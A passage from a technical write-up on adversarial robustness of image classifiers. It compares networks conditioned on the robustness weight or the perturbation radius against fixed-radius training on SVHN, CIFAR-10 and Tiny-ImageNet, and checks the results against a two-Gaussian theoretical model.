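The network needs λ as an additional input so that it can use a different rule for each value. Without this input, it would have to use the same rule for every draw. Its mean loss would then depend only on the mean of λ, which is one third here, so random draws would be no different from a fixed λ of one third.

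At first, the network tended to fit either the clean images or the attacked ones, and the statistics of features from clean training differed sharply from those for every positive λ. Wang and colleagues solved this by giving the network two sets of normalisation layers, one for λ = 0 and one for all other values.

On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, one network's clean accuracy then ranged from 94.4% to 97.1%, while its attacked accuracy fell from 62.2% to 37.3%. With ordinary normalisation, attacked accuracy stayed near 62% and clean accuracy stayed below 94% for every λ from 0.1 to 1. At values of λ not used in training, such as 0.15 and 0.7, the network matched or exceeded networks trained separately for those values.

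### A range of radii on CIFAR-10

Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, minimise the worst-case loss averaged over a distribution of perturbation radii ε. They give ε to the network, which uses it to rescale its features. The training radii are 0, 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, with extra weight on 0. They compare this network with others, including networks trained at a single radius and one trained on uniformly distributed radii without being given ε.

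The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for a medium-sized network, ResNet-18, under a 20-step PGD attack. All figures are accuracies in per cent, and the last column is the mean over the five test radii.

| Training radius (steps of 1/255) | Test radius 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.1 | 57.9 | 8.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 32.4 |
| 1 | 93.1 | 86.8 | 76.8 | 51.0 | 20.5 | 65.6 |
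| 2 | 91.1 | 85.8 | 79.3 | 61.4 | 28.7 | 69.3 |
| 4 | 88.5 | 83.9 | 78.6 | 65.5 | 36.6 | 70.6 |
| 8 | 84.1 | 80.3 | 75.8 | 65.7 | 43.1 | 69.8 |
| Uniform, ε not given | 87.6 | 83.8 | 78.6 | 67.0 | 39.2 | 71.2 |
| Several, ε given | 93.9 | 87.5 | 80.5 | 66.4 | 45.2 | 74.7 |

Training with random radii but without ε as an input gives a mean accuracy only 0.6 points higher than training with the best fixed radius. Choosing the best fixed-radius network separately for each test radius gives a mean of 74.0%. The single network that receives ε as an input does slightly better, with 4.6% more parameters than an ordinary network.

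The advantage does not hold on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. At every test radius, the network that receives ε is less accurate than the best fixed-radius network for that radius. Its mean accuracy of 45.7% is also below the 46.2% of a single network trained at 4/255. With a larger architecture, this gap grows from 0.5 to 2.5 percentage points (49.4% against 51.9%).

A network that takes ε as an input also needs someone to supply its value. A user can choose ε according to how cautious the system should be, but will not know the radius an attacker will use.

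Training with random attack sizes has also helped in reinforcement learning, where a system learns actions from rewards. In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents trained with one attack size performed poorly under much smaller or larger attacks, while agents trained with uniformly drawn sizes were robust over a broader range.

### Measured frontiers

The networks in the last table are far from the best available. At 8/255, the highest accuracy in the table is 45%, compared with the 71% that Frank cites for a leading method on the same images. PGD accuracy is also only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

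*VanillaBench* (2026) measures how much clean accuracy is lost in exchange for robustness in models from RobustBench, a public ranking of defences. It plots each model's clean and robust accuracy beside the clean accuracy of a standard model with the same architecture or, for 94 of the 184 matched entries, a closely related one. *VanillaBench* deliberately gives no weighted score, on the grounds that any single number hides information. This objection applies to R(f, Q) as a way of reporting results, but a training method still needs a single objective to minimise.

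*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) traces the frontiers between clean and robust accuracy for networks pretrained on a large image dataset and fine-tuned on five smaller ones. Over the last 2 points of improvement in clean accuracy, robustness changed least on CIFAR-10. The trade-off was steeper on datasets with finer distinctions, such as bird species and dog breeds. The paper compares fine-tuning methods by the area under their frontiers, so the result depends on which part of the frontier each method reaches.

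### Theory against experiment

Hou and Liu's results allow a rough test of the effective radius. In the two-Gaussian model, averaging over radii gives the same rule as using a single radius, usually somewhat above the mean. The network trained on uniform radii falls between the networks trained at 4/255 and 8/255 in both clean accuracy and accuracy at 8/255. Interpolating between those two networks gives an equivalent radius of 4.8/255 from clean accuracy and 5.6/255 from accuracy at 8/255. Both are above the mean training radius, as predicted, whether the five radii are equally likely (a mean of 3/255) or the radius is uniform on the whole range (a mean of 4/255).

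The match is imperfect at a test radius of 4/255, where the uniform network beats every fixed-radius network, including the one trained for that radius. No network could beat an optimal classifier for that radius, so unless the 1.3-point difference is noise, fixed-radius training did not find one.

Not knowing the radius lowers accuracy more for the networks than in the Gaussian example. The uniform network's mean is 2.8 points below the mean obtained by using the best fixed-radius network at each radius. The corresponding gap in the Gaussian example, with two equally likely radii, was 0.6 points. The networks' gap also reflects imperfect training, so it does not measure the gap for optimal classifiers.

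Other predictions remain untested. Experiments on photographs with ten or more classes cannot test whether linear rules suffice for two round Gaussian classes. Wang and colleagues vary only the weight in a sum, so their curves cannot include frontier points that no weighted sum can reach. For small radii, the theory predicts that two distributions with the same mean radius give nearly the same classifier. This could be tested by training one network with a fixed radius of 1/255 and another with a radius of 0 or 2/255, chosen with equal probability.
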